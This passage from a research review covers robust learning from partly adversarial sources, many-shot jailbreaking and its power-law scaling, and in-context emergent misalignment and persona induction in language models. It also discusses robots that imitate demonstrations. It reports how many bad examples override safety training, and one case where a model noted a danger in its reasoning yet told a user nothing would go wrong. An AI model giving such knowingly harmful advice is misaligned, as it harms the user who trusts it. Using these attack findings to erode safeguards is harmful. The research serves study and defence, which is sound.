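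Even a small chance of such a hidden common cause limits how much a crowd's agreement can prove. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this limit for police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time, but that in a badly run line-up every witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is badly run, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 per cent certainty. Beyond a certain point, further agreement makes guilt less likely, because witnesses at a properly run line-up would have disagreed by then. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

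The same reasoning applies to the illustration. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one attacker controls every demonstrator in view and has all of them show the wrong action. If each demonstrator shows A once, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 51 with four demonstrators and falls to 21 with ten, instead of climbing to 55 million. An attacker who added a natural-looking number of mistakes would avoid the suspicion that unanimity arouses, but the ratio would still level off at 99, the odds against an attack. Raising that limit requires making impersonation harder, for instance by checking identities, rather than adding more demonstrators.

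### When the bad sources are in the majority

Statisticians have studied the same problem as estimating a quantity from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. One sufficiently extreme value can move the average anywhere, but the median is much more robust. If three honest people hang a pan at 150, 152 and 155 centimetres and two pranksters hang it at 300, the median is 155, still one of the honest heights. With a third prankster it falls between an honest height and 300, and with a fourth it is 300. In general, the median is safe only while honest sources outnumber the others.

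No formula can avoid this if it must return a single answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why. If half the data are real and the other half are an exact copy shifted by a large amount, the data contain two equally plausible clusters, and nothing in them indicates which is real.

They show that a learner can often still narrow the answer to a short list. If a fraction α of the data is honest, the length of the list depends on 1/α, not on the size of the data set, and at least one entry is close to the truth. This works because false data that resemble the honest data can shift the estimate only a little, while false data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can list as another candidate.

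A learner can then use a small amount of trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and expect about log m verified examples to be enough to choose among m candidates. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the approach to a class of yes-or-no judgements collected from crowd workers, most of whom are adversarial. The final answer can be no better than the best entry on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced rather inaccurate lists.

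A recent method for learning from demonstrations runs into the same tie. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used six simulated demonstrators who controlled walking and swimming bodies and mixed good and poor behaviour in different proportions. Their algorithm learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Because the demonstrators differ only in how often they act well, it can use these predictions to separate the two kinds of behaviour and estimate each demonstrator's skill. But it may swap the labels and rate the worst demonstrator as the best. The researchers therefore ask an expert to check a few labels, and reverse all the labels if most of those checked are wrong. They used five checks, but one worked about as well.

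Once the labels were settled, the agent earned at least twice the reward of competing methods when the demonstrators' share of good behaviour ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When every demonstrator behaved well only 5 to 15 per cent of the time, the first stage was much less reliable, and on one task fewer than half of the actions it labelled as good were good. A second stage, in which the agent practised and the algorithm revised its labels, corrected most of these errors. In these tests, the demonstrators never adapted to the algorithm, and all used the same good policy and the same poor one. These conditions are much simpler than those in a household or a workplace.

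All of these methods compare sources, so they need several. An in-context social learner often sees only one person, so it has no majority, median or difference in skill between demonstrators to use. It can still use trusted information from elsewhere, such as prior knowledge, what its owner tells it or the result of trying the action itself. In the five-sphere game, the penalty at the second sphere could have served this purpose, but the DeepMind agent had never learned to use it to judge its partner.

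## How does a language model's behaviour change as examples accumulate in its prompt?

The DeepMind agent watched one partner at a time, and few tests measured how its behaviour changed as it saw more. Language models, like the agent, can take up a behaviour from examples without any change to their weights. The effect of more examples is easier to study in these models because a researcher can set the exact number, from none to several hundred. As examples accumulate, behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid can return, and it can also spread to questions unrelated to the examples.

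### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It reads a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the most probable continuation is the French for that word. Learning a task from examples in the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. Each example is called a shot, and it affects the model only while it remains in the prompt.

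A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits how many examples, or shots, a prompt can hold. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) notes that the largest windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels.

More examples usually help with ordinary tasks. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) gave models up to 1,000 sample translations into languages with little available text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2 to 18 points higher with 1,000 examples than with 10, depending on the language, on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Translation into English improved much less.

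Extra examples can also lower a model's score. In *AdapShot* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 68 per cent on a language task with a fixed set of 256 examples, and 86 per cent with about 60. The 60-example method also varied the number of examples to suit each question, which may explain part of the difference.

### The power law of 2024

Anil and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested many-shot manipulation, which means shifting a model's behaviour by putting many examples in its prompt. Their examples showed behaviour that developers have tried to train out: answers to dangerous requests, insulting replies to harmless questions, and yes-or-no answers that express malign traits such as psychopathy. Five examples of insults or of help with dangerous requests had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On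 the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to shift every model in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

The change followed a regular curve. With n examples in the prompt,

−E[log P(unwanted response | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to a particular unwanted response. It is large when the response is improbable and falls towards zero as the response becomes certain. Log-probabilities let the researchers detect changes in the probability of responses that were still too rare to turn up in a sample.

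C sets the curve's starting height, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that it approaches but never crosses. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns the right-hand side into log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The intercept, log C, measures how improbable the unwanted response is at the start, and the steepness of the slope, α, measures how quickly examples make it more probable.

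If, to use invented numbers, C = 10, α = ½ and K = 0 for a single unwanted response, its negative log-probability halves each time the number of examples quadruples. The probability of the response is then 0.005 per cent after one example, 8 per cent after 16 and 54 per cent after 256. Doubling C would delay this change but not prevent it, because the model would need four times as many examples to reach any given probability. If α were zero, further examples would have no effect.

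Learning on harmless tasks, such as logic puzzles and general-knowledge questions, followed similar curves. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, suggests that the power law is a general property of in-context learning. If the same mechanism underlies both cases, developers may find it hard to stop a model learning bad behaviour from examples without also weakening its ability to learn useful tasks from them.

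Anil and colleagues compared versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes and found that, on many tasks, the larger ones had a higher α, meaning they learned faster from the same examples. Ordinary safety training made the unwanted response less probable at the outset but did not reduce α. Training on prompts that contained up to ten bad examples followed by a good response did not reduce it either.

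*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a replication published a year later, found the same power-law relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, but a different effect of training. Teaching the model to respond well after up to 65 bad examples, many more than in the 2024 study's training, made the slope much flatter and in some tests removed it. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. The longer training prompts may explain the different result, but the two experiments also used different models, and the replication tested no more than 48 examples. Training can therefore flatten the slope, but nobody has shown that it stays flat over hundreds of examples.

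### Do harmless examples matter too?

In the 2024 experiments, a model that saw an assistant answer a hundred dangerous requests could have learned either that the assistant answers dangerous requests or that it answers everything. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated these possibilities by mixing examples of help with harmful requests and examples of help with harmless ones. They then put 1,404 new harmful requests to four models and recorded how often each complied.

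Let N_h be the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. If the model learns only that the assistant complies, the probability of compliance depends on the total, N_h + N_b. If harmless examples add no new information because the model already helps with harmless requests, the probability depends on N_h alone. Otherwise, the two numbers have separate effects. Harmless examples might amplify the effect of harmful ones by encouraging general cooperation, or dilute it by reinforcing the model's usual role.

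The total number of examples in the prompt did not by itself predict compliance in any of the models. With that number held fixed, Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 32B generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied throughout, and changing the share of harmful examples made only a small difference.

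The researchers next held the number of harmful examples fixed, added harmless ones and fitted the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

Harmless examples dilute the effect when β₂ is negative and amplify it when β₂ is positive. The coefficient was −0.20 for Gemma and −0.18 for Llama. At −0.20, adding 31 harmless examples halves the odds of compliance. OLMo's coefficient was indistinguishable from zero, and GPT-OSS-20B's was slightly positive, at 0.03.

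OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless examples stopped raising compliance with harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, β₂ was 0.09, meaning that 31 harmless examples raised the odds of compliance by more than a third. After direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, the effect was gone. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β₂ unchanged.

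Preference training therefore seems to have separated being helpful from being willing to help with anything, although harmful examples still raised OLMo's compliance afterwards. The comparison covers only one model's training history, so preference training may not have the same effect on other models. GPT-OSS-20B was by far the most robust of the four models. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist long runs of harmful examples, but they could not check this without access to earlier versions.

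The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, the three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful ones came last. Moving the harmful examples from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 13 percentage points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma.

A model can also copy the style of the examples without copying their behaviour. When every sample answer opened with the same neutral label, Llama used that label in 87 per cent of its refusals. Gemma almost never used the label when it refused, though it often copied an opening phrase when it complied.

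### How far does the change spread?

In the experiments so far, the test question resembled the examples. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bad examples in a prompt could also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can have this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers on other subjects.

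Eleven models received 16 examples of bad advice on one subject, either medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then answered up to 48 open-ended questions, none on the same subject as the examples. A second test replaced the bad advice with common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage it rated coherent but misaligned.

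| Model | After bad advice on one subject | After harmless falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0 | 3.4 |
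| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

With no examples in the prompt, the judge flagged only one answer from any model, and on inspection that answer was unfriendly but legal. Two of the researchers checked 136 answers and agreed with the judge on more than 90 per cent of them. Where they disagreed, the judge was usually too lenient.

Falsehoods in the prompt led to about as many harmful answers as dangerous advice did, although the researchers had removed any falsehoods that were directly harmful. After reading just two, that bulls hate red and that people use only a small part of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino. The rate of harmful answers rose as the number of examples increased from 2 to 32. Mixing in true answers lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero.

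Larger models did not generally give fewer misaligned answers. In nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same company, the larger model's rate of misaligned answers was clearly higher in five and clearly lower in one. Letting a model reason before it answered did not help either. Gemini 3 Flash gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time with reasoning and 12.8 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

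The models' written reasoning suggests that they were not simply misled about what was safe. Of the 264 reasoning records that accompanied misaligned answers, 67 per cent contained a word such as "dangerous", "reckless" or "harm". In one example, a good swimmer who had never dived planned to try a friend's scuba gear in the ocean and asked what could go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning would break the pattern of wrong answers, and replied that nothing bad would happen.

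Afonin and colleagues concluded that the models' trained tendency to give safe answers conflicted with their trained tendency to continue the pattern in the prompt. They tested this by adding a short instruction to prioritise either safety or the context. The safety instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24.2 to 1.2 per cent, and the context instruction raised it to 41.2 per cent. The rates for Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking moved in the same directions. Grok 4's rate fell with the safety instruction but did not rise with the context instruction.

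In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues broadly changed a model's behaviour using examples that were true and harmless. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, covering details such as his birthplace, his daily habits and his taste in music. No single detail identified him or expressed a political view. They then asked the model for its name, its parents' names, and its place and year of birth.

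With about six facts in the prompt, the model answered as Hitler half the time, and with about 15 it nearly always did. The rate barely rose at first, then rose steeply, then levelled off. As the model adopted the persona, its answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned. On five open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its average alignment rating fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, the rating fell only from about 91 to 74, because the persona had little effect on its answers to many of them, particularly those about AI and society.

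Other models differed in how readily they changed. GPT-4.1 took on the Hitler persona about 90 per cent of the time, but its alignment rating stayed between 70 and 80. GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three open models. How readily a model changed also depended on the persona. A single fact made GPT-4.1 answer as the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film about 44 per cent of the time, though it had resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did.

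Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, produced essentially no change of persona even with 90 facts in the prompt, although fine-tuning on them had changed models' behaviour in an earlier study. Similarly, Afonin and colleagues saw no misaligned answers when they put 64 examples of insecure code in the prompts of four Gemini and Qwen models, and an earlier test of GPT-4o with up to 256 examples had the same result.

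Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are much newer than the 2024 models but are still susceptible, while GPT-OSS-20B and several Qwen models barely respond in the same tests. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's age or size. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the tests on Gemini 3 Pro used at most 32 examples, so they don't show how several hundred would affect a current frontier model.

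### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

One explanation is that a model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text it is reading. Its training text came from many kinds of writer, including helpful assistants, comedians and fraudsters. A prompt full of insults is more likely to come from a rude speaker than from a polite one, so the model predicts more rudeness.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose the model entertains several possible tasks or personas. Persona m has a prior probability ρ_m before any examples appear, and gives each example a probability P_m. By Bayes' rule, after n similar examples the probability of persona m is proportional to ρ_m P_mⁿ. The probability of seeing the same behaviour again is the average of the P_m values, weighted by how probable each persona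 has become:

P(next example | n examples) = Σ ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m P_mⁿ

Real examples differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues replace n with κn, where κ is a learning efficiency estimated from the data. (They write it as K, which already stands for the floor in the power law.) With only two personas, one unwanted and one ordinary, the odds of the unwanted one are

(ρ_unwanted / ρ_ordinary) × (P_unwanted / P_ordinary)^(κn)

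Suppose the unwanted persona starts at odds of one in a million, is 90 times as likely as the ordinary one to produce each example, and κ is 0.1. Its probability is about 0.1 per cent after 16 examples, 64 per cent after 32 and more than 99.9 per cent after 48. If safety training made its starting odds a thousand times lower, it would still overtake the ordinary persona after about 46 examples, rather than about 31.

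Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They found signs that the extra training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. This agrees with the 2024 finding that safety training changed the intercept but not the slope.

In their experiments on small models trained from scratch, light fine-tuning mostly changed the priors. Heavier fine-tuning also weakened the models' knowledge of the behaviours it suppressed, though larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Direct preference optimisation altered that knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did. Training can therefore do more than lower a prior, as Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter slopes also suggest.

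### A gradual build-up and a sudden switch

In the formula by Arora and colleagues, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume instead that each example adds less than the one before. They write the log-odds of the unwanted persona after N examples as

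log-odds = b + γ N^(1−d)

Here b is the starting log-odds, which is negative for a persona the model seldom adopts. γ is the strength of the evidence, and d, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which further examples lose their effect. (The original uses α for d.) The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts the log-odds into a probability. It is S-shaped, so as the log-odds rise smoothly, the probability barely changes while they are far below zero, climbs quickly as they pass through zero, and levels off above it.

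Take b = −6, γ = 1 and d = ½. The unwanted persona has a probability of about 0.2 per cent with no examples, 5 per cent with nine, 50 per cent with 36 and 95 per cent with 81. Someone who tested the model with only nine examples might conclude that it was fairly safe. The crossover, where the two personas are equally probable, comes at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−d))

With these numbers, doubling the distance b from −6 to −12 quadruples the crossover, from 36 examples to 144. In the formula by Arora and colleagues, where every example counts equally, the crossover would only double. Safety training that lowers the prior therefore gives more protection if later examples count for less.

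Bigelow and colleagues' model also covers activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. The model treats steering as a change in the prior that adds a term a·m to the log-odds, where m is the strength of the push and a measures its effect. Steering should then shift the whole S-curve, so that the language model needs fewer or more examples to switch.

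The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The model answered yes-or-no questions after reading up to 128 examples, at different steering strengths. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and its predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The researchers also tested two other models of similar size. These correlations are high, but the researchers held back steering strengths, not whole personas, so the test does not show that the formula can predict the crossover for a persona that has never been measured. The formula also describes average behaviour, with only two personas in competition.

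Berczi and colleagues found that the same formula fitted their Hitler curve well. They added a term for fine-tuning, so that training and examples both shift the same log-odds. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 into the Hitler persona and then filled its prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. These answers recovered about 68 per cent of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning but only 14 per cent after five, as one would expect if the extra training had shifted the starting log-odds too far for the examples to fully reverse.

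### Examples as temporary training

Another explanation is that reading examples has much the same effect on a network as being trained on them, except that the effect disappears with the prompt. In ordinary fine-tuning on N harmful examples, an algorithm computes the gradient of the error on each one, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights Θ the opposite way, which makes the harmful answers more probable:

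ΔΘ = −η Σ ∇L_i

where L_i is the error on example i and η is the step size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose that examples in the prompt leave the weights alone but move the network's internal representation Z of the final question about as far as such a step would:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇L_i

Researchers studied how harmful examples in a prompt change the way Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B represent a harmful request. They first located the regions of internal activity that correspond to harmful and harmless requests, then tracked a single harmful request as they placed more harmful examples before it. With one example, the request's representation lay in the harmful region. It moved steadily toward the harmless region with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it was among the harmless requests, which the models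 do not refuse.

The measurements show a gradual internal shift, but the mathematics explains less of it than Chen and colleagues suggest. They treat the examples as a gradient step, an equivalence they take from earlier theoretical work, and then approximate the result. Their formula also divides by the number of examples, N, so it averages the examples instead of adding them up. Sixteen similar examples would move the representation no further than one, unless the step size grew with N.

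### Which explanation fits the data?

Even the power law gives an S-shaped curve when the probability of a response is plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples, so a sudden switch is compatible with all the formulas. Arora and colleagues fitted four of the formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for a logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

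The Bayesian formula is slightly better at forecasting. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5 per cent of a curve from their small models and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. The formulas also give different predictions for what happens long after the switch. Under the power law with K = 0, the remaining chance of a normal response shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−α), while in the belief-dynamics model it shrinks much faster. This difference would be hard to check because many models perform worse near the end of their context window, which is why Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of their data.

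The insecure code, German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names changed behaviour under fine-tuning but not as examples in a prompt, so the two methods do not work in just the same way. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can evoke only a persona that the model has already learned well, and that a list of dishes identifies a persona less clearly than a life story does. This explanation fits the Bayesian account, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Nobody has tested it by measuring how well a model has learned a persona and then predicting whether examples would evoke it.

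The mixed examples are harder to use as a test of the Bayesian account, because it can explain any of the results. Harmless answers should make no difference, as in OLMo, if an ordinary assistant and one that helps with anything are equally likely to give them, but should dilute the harmful examples, as in Llama and Gemma, if the ordinary assistant is more likely to give them. Predicting the result in advance would require measuring those likelihoods separately for each model.

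The effect of order is a problem for every formula here. Adding up evidence or averaging gradients gives the same result in any order, yet Gemma's compliance changed by 35 percentage points when the same examples were reordered. A Bayesian model could account for this by assuming that the speaker may change partway through the prompt, which would make recent examples better evidence than old ones. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Bigelow and colleagues make that assumption.

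## How far is an agent that follows people like a model that follows its prompt?

The DeepMind agent and a prompted language model both change what they do while their weights stay fixed, and in both, bad examples can bring out behaviour that the developers did not want. These similarities suggest, but do not establish, that someone who leads a robot astray and someone who fills a prompt with bad examples are exploiting the same weakness. The table compares the two systems with a third that falls between them, robots that imitate a demonstration supplied at the time of use. These robots copy movements, as the DeepMind agent does, but receive the demonstration as part of their input, as a language model does.

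| | DeepMind agent | Robot given a demonstration | Language model given examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where copying comes from | Reward, which following the partner earned | Training to reproduce one recording of a task while seeing another | Training to predict text, followed by training against some behaviour |
| How much it takes | One partner, watched for half an episode | Usually one demonstration, sometimes up to 16 | From one fact to several hundred examples |
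| Does it see the consequences? | Yes, as a reward or penalty | It sees the scene change but gets no score | Only if somebody writes them into the prompt |
| Who controls what it observes? | Whoever shares its world | Whoever can supply a recording | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt |
| Acts or claims? | Movements only | Recorded movements, often with an instruction | Text, which may describe things that never happened |
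| How long does the change last? | Until its memory resets | While the recording is in its input | While the text is in the prompt, or whenever saved files bring it back |
| Does it spread to other behaviour? | Unknown | Unknown | Sometimes |

### Which likenesses rest on experiments?

The best-supported similarity is that both can follow a demonstrated pattern despite information that contradicts it. The DeepMind agent kept following the anti-expert while its network received repeated penalties, and several language models gave dangerous advice after naming the danger in their written reasoning. We can only guess whether the two kinds of network fail for the same reason, because the evidence about the agent comes from one unit in its memory, while the evidence about the language models comes from their reasoning and their response to an added instruction.

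The power law and the S-shaped persona shifts apply to the agent only by analogy, because its tests did not track how its behaviour changed with each further lap it watched. The analogy does suggest why the agent followed so readily. Its training rewarded following, so it began every episode inclined to follow. Safety training, by contrast, makes a language model's unwanted responses improbable, and the examples in its prompt have to overcome that. A language model can also switch quickly where training has opposed the change less strongly. GPT-4.1, for example, often answered as the Terminator after being given a single fact.

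The contrast between one demonstration and hundreds of examples also depends on what is counted. In *JEDI*, a study of robots that learn from many demonstrations, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that one demonstration spans hundreds of control steps. Even after thinning, it takes up thousands of tokens, as many as dozens of short questions and answers.

Somebody who wants to mislead the DeepMind agent has to be in its world and act out the wrong route, whereas the writer of a prompt can invent 256 conversations. Those conversations usually show an assistant replying, so the model continues what looks like a record of its own past answers, while the agent has to translate another body's movements into its own. Continuing one's own apparent habits and copying someone else may be different skills, even if both can lead to bad behaviour.

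The agent could also have used the penalties to discover that its partner was wrong. A language model lacks this opportunity, because a typical prompt full of bad answers contains no information about what happened to the people who received them. GoalCycle3D contains only one kind of task, so the effects of a wrong demonstration could not spread to unrelated behaviour.

### How does a demonstration become part of a robot's input?

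In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) built a robot policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, and examined how it uses a demonstration. A person records the task, for instance with a handheld gripper that carries an iPhone. The software cuts the recording into chunks, typically a second long. Each chunk contains one set of camera images, the gripper's position and all the movements up to the next chunk. The network condenses each chunk into a single vector.

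As the robot works, the network compares the current camera view with all the chunks and relies most on the relevant ones. A second network combines this information with the current view and produces the next movements by starting from random ones and refining them in steps.

Training needs no reward. The researchers take one recording as the demonstration and train the network to reproduce the movements in other recordings of the same task, with the objects in different places. *Any2Act* pairs 1.2 million recordings from 10,000 tasks in the same way. These robots therefore resemble the DeepMind agent in an important way, because the demonstration always showed the right task during training. Liang and colleagues made a partial exception by adding one to four demonstrations of other tasks, as distractors, to one training example in five.

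Patel and colleagues also recorded which chunks the network attended to while it copied a drawing. Its attention moved through the demonstration in step with the robot's progress. When the researchers erased part of the drawing, its attention jumped back to the matching point and then moved forward again. A mistake halfway through a demonstration would presumably affect the robot at the same point in the task.

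*Any2Act* builds this tracking into the system. The robot receives only the short part of the demonstration near its estimated point in the task, and if it drops an object, the software can return to an earlier part so the robot tries again. The system also converts human videos, simulated runs and recordings from other robots into the camera views and movements of the robot doing the task. Some of the simulated runs came from a language model controlling a virtual copy of the robot. With those runs, the robot succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent with recordings made on the robot itself. The demonstrator can therefore be another AI system, and the robot could copy that system's mistakes.

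### When does the robot really use what it was shown?

A robot can succeed without learning anything from the demonstration if the scene makes the task obvious. Researchers therefore use scenes that allow several tasks, or swap the demonstration and check whether the robot's behaviour changes.

Patel and colleagues found that the variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of recordings of each task. They trained one policy on 2,000 computer-generated drawings and tested it on 50 new ones made by a person. Its error was 81 per cent lower than that of a similar policy that saw only a picture of the finished drawing. Policies could copy new drawings only when trained on many tasks, and their error kept falling until there were about 1,000 tasks.

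After training on just three tasks, all ways of folding a sweater, the robot followed demonstrations less reliably than verbal instructions. The researchers tested each fold 25 times with a demonstration and 25 times with an instruction. With an instruction, the robot succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of attempts at every fold. With a demonstration, it always folded the right arm correctly but succeeded in only 76 per cent of attempts at the left arm and 60 per cent at folding from the bottom up. In all ten failures at the last task, it competently carried out some or all of a different fold. The demonstrator was right and the robot did something else, which is the reverse of the anti-expert result. A robot this unreliable at following demonstrations might avoid copying some bad ones, but only because it also fails to copy good ones.

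The training target matters too. Liang and colleagues compress each demonstration into a small set of vectors and train a second network to predict, from those vectors and the current view, what the robot's camera will show at the next important moment. The current view alone often makes that prediction easy, so the network could ignore the demonstration. They therefore add a penalty for each substitute demonstration:

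penalty = max(0, m + err(C) − err(C′))

Here err(C) is the prediction error with the right demonstration, err(C′) is the error with one that shows a different task or a different way of doing the same task, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears only when swapping in the other demonstration raises the error by at least m, so the network must retain whatever distinguishes the two. DeepMind's attention loss had a similar purpose, because without it the agent ignored its partner.

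In simulation, the team showed the robot a goal other than the one it would pursue by default and gave no verbal instruction. The robot pursued the demonstrated goal in 74.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 34.1 per cent for a version trained without the prediction target and the penalty. When two demonstrations differed only in the order in which the robot should put away two objects, the full version matched the order 84.1 per cent of the time and the simpler one 52.2 per cent, little better than chance. A demonstrator can therefore have much more influence over one robot than over another with the same architecture and training data.

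It can also be difficult to tell what a demonstrator was trying to do, because the same movements can fit several goals. *ICLR* adds a line to the camera image in each demonstration to show where the gripper will go next. In simulated scenes that allowed several tasks, the better version of this method averaged 54 per cent success on unseen tasks, compared with 16 per cent for an earlier method.

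Robots also seem to take different information from examples than language models do. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports that language models draw mainly on the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and much less on which answer goes with which question. The drawing policy needed the details of the demonstration, and its error grew when Patel and colleagues removed the movements or kept fewer than one image per second.

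A demonstration does not always help a capable language model control a robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 78 of 340 trials without a demonstration. It completed 61 after seeing one as images and gripper positions, and 44 after reading a description of one. One suggested explanation is that the model already understood the tasks but lacked the precision to carry them out, but the experiment could not separate this from the effects of a longer prompt or of chance.

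### When the demonstration contradicts the instruction

A household robot might see a guest put the plates away first after its owner has asked for the cups first. Liang and colleagues tested such conflicts, and their system usually obeyed the instruction. In simulation, they stated the order of two objects in words and gave the robot eight demonstrations of the opposite order. The robot completed the instructed order in 78.8 per cent of 80 trials, compared with 45 per cent for the version with simpler training.

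The version that copied demonstrations more faithfully when no order was stated was also better at setting them aside when the instruction was explicit, so a model can attend to demonstrations without obeying them.

Liang and colleagues saw the same tendency in a much smaller sample of trials with a real two-armed robot. The robot followed the instruction in 6 of 10 trials with one contrary or ambiguous human demonstration, and in 8 of 10 with eight. When the demonstrations disagreed with one another, it pursued the majority's goal in 10 of 15 trials. The researchers counted following the majority as success, but a robot that always did so would also follow a hostile majority.

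### Faulty demonstrations and faulty imitation

No one tried to mislead the robot in any of these studies. The contradictory demonstrations showed something else done competently, so they were closer to unrepresentative demonstrations than to malicious ones.

Patel and colleagues came closest to testing carelessness, by altering the demonstrations given to the drawing policy. With clean demonstrations, its average error was 3.43 pixels. Slowing a demonstration by a quarter raised this to 3.64, shaking the line to 3.69 and adding three pauses to 4.26. The policy still performed fairly well, but all these changes leave the intended drawing intact. A careless person may also draw the wrong shape, put something in the wrong place or abandon one attempt and start another.

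Demonstrations can also be irrelevant to the task. Liang and colleagues added 16 demonstrations of other tasks to the robot's collection and had their system choose eight to use. It favours demonstrations that help predict what happens in the others, giving more weight to those that began in a similar scene. The additions lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points with this method and by 13.3 points when the eight were chosen at random. The method assumes that most of the collection shows the intended task, so somebody who supplied most of the recordings could make the honest ones look irrelevant.

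Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy of this kind will also follow wrong or harmful demonstrations. They recommend controlling who can add to the collection and keeping separate limits on the robot's speed, force and workspace. They also suggest measuring how much control demonstrators have over a robot by how often it follows a swapped demonstration.

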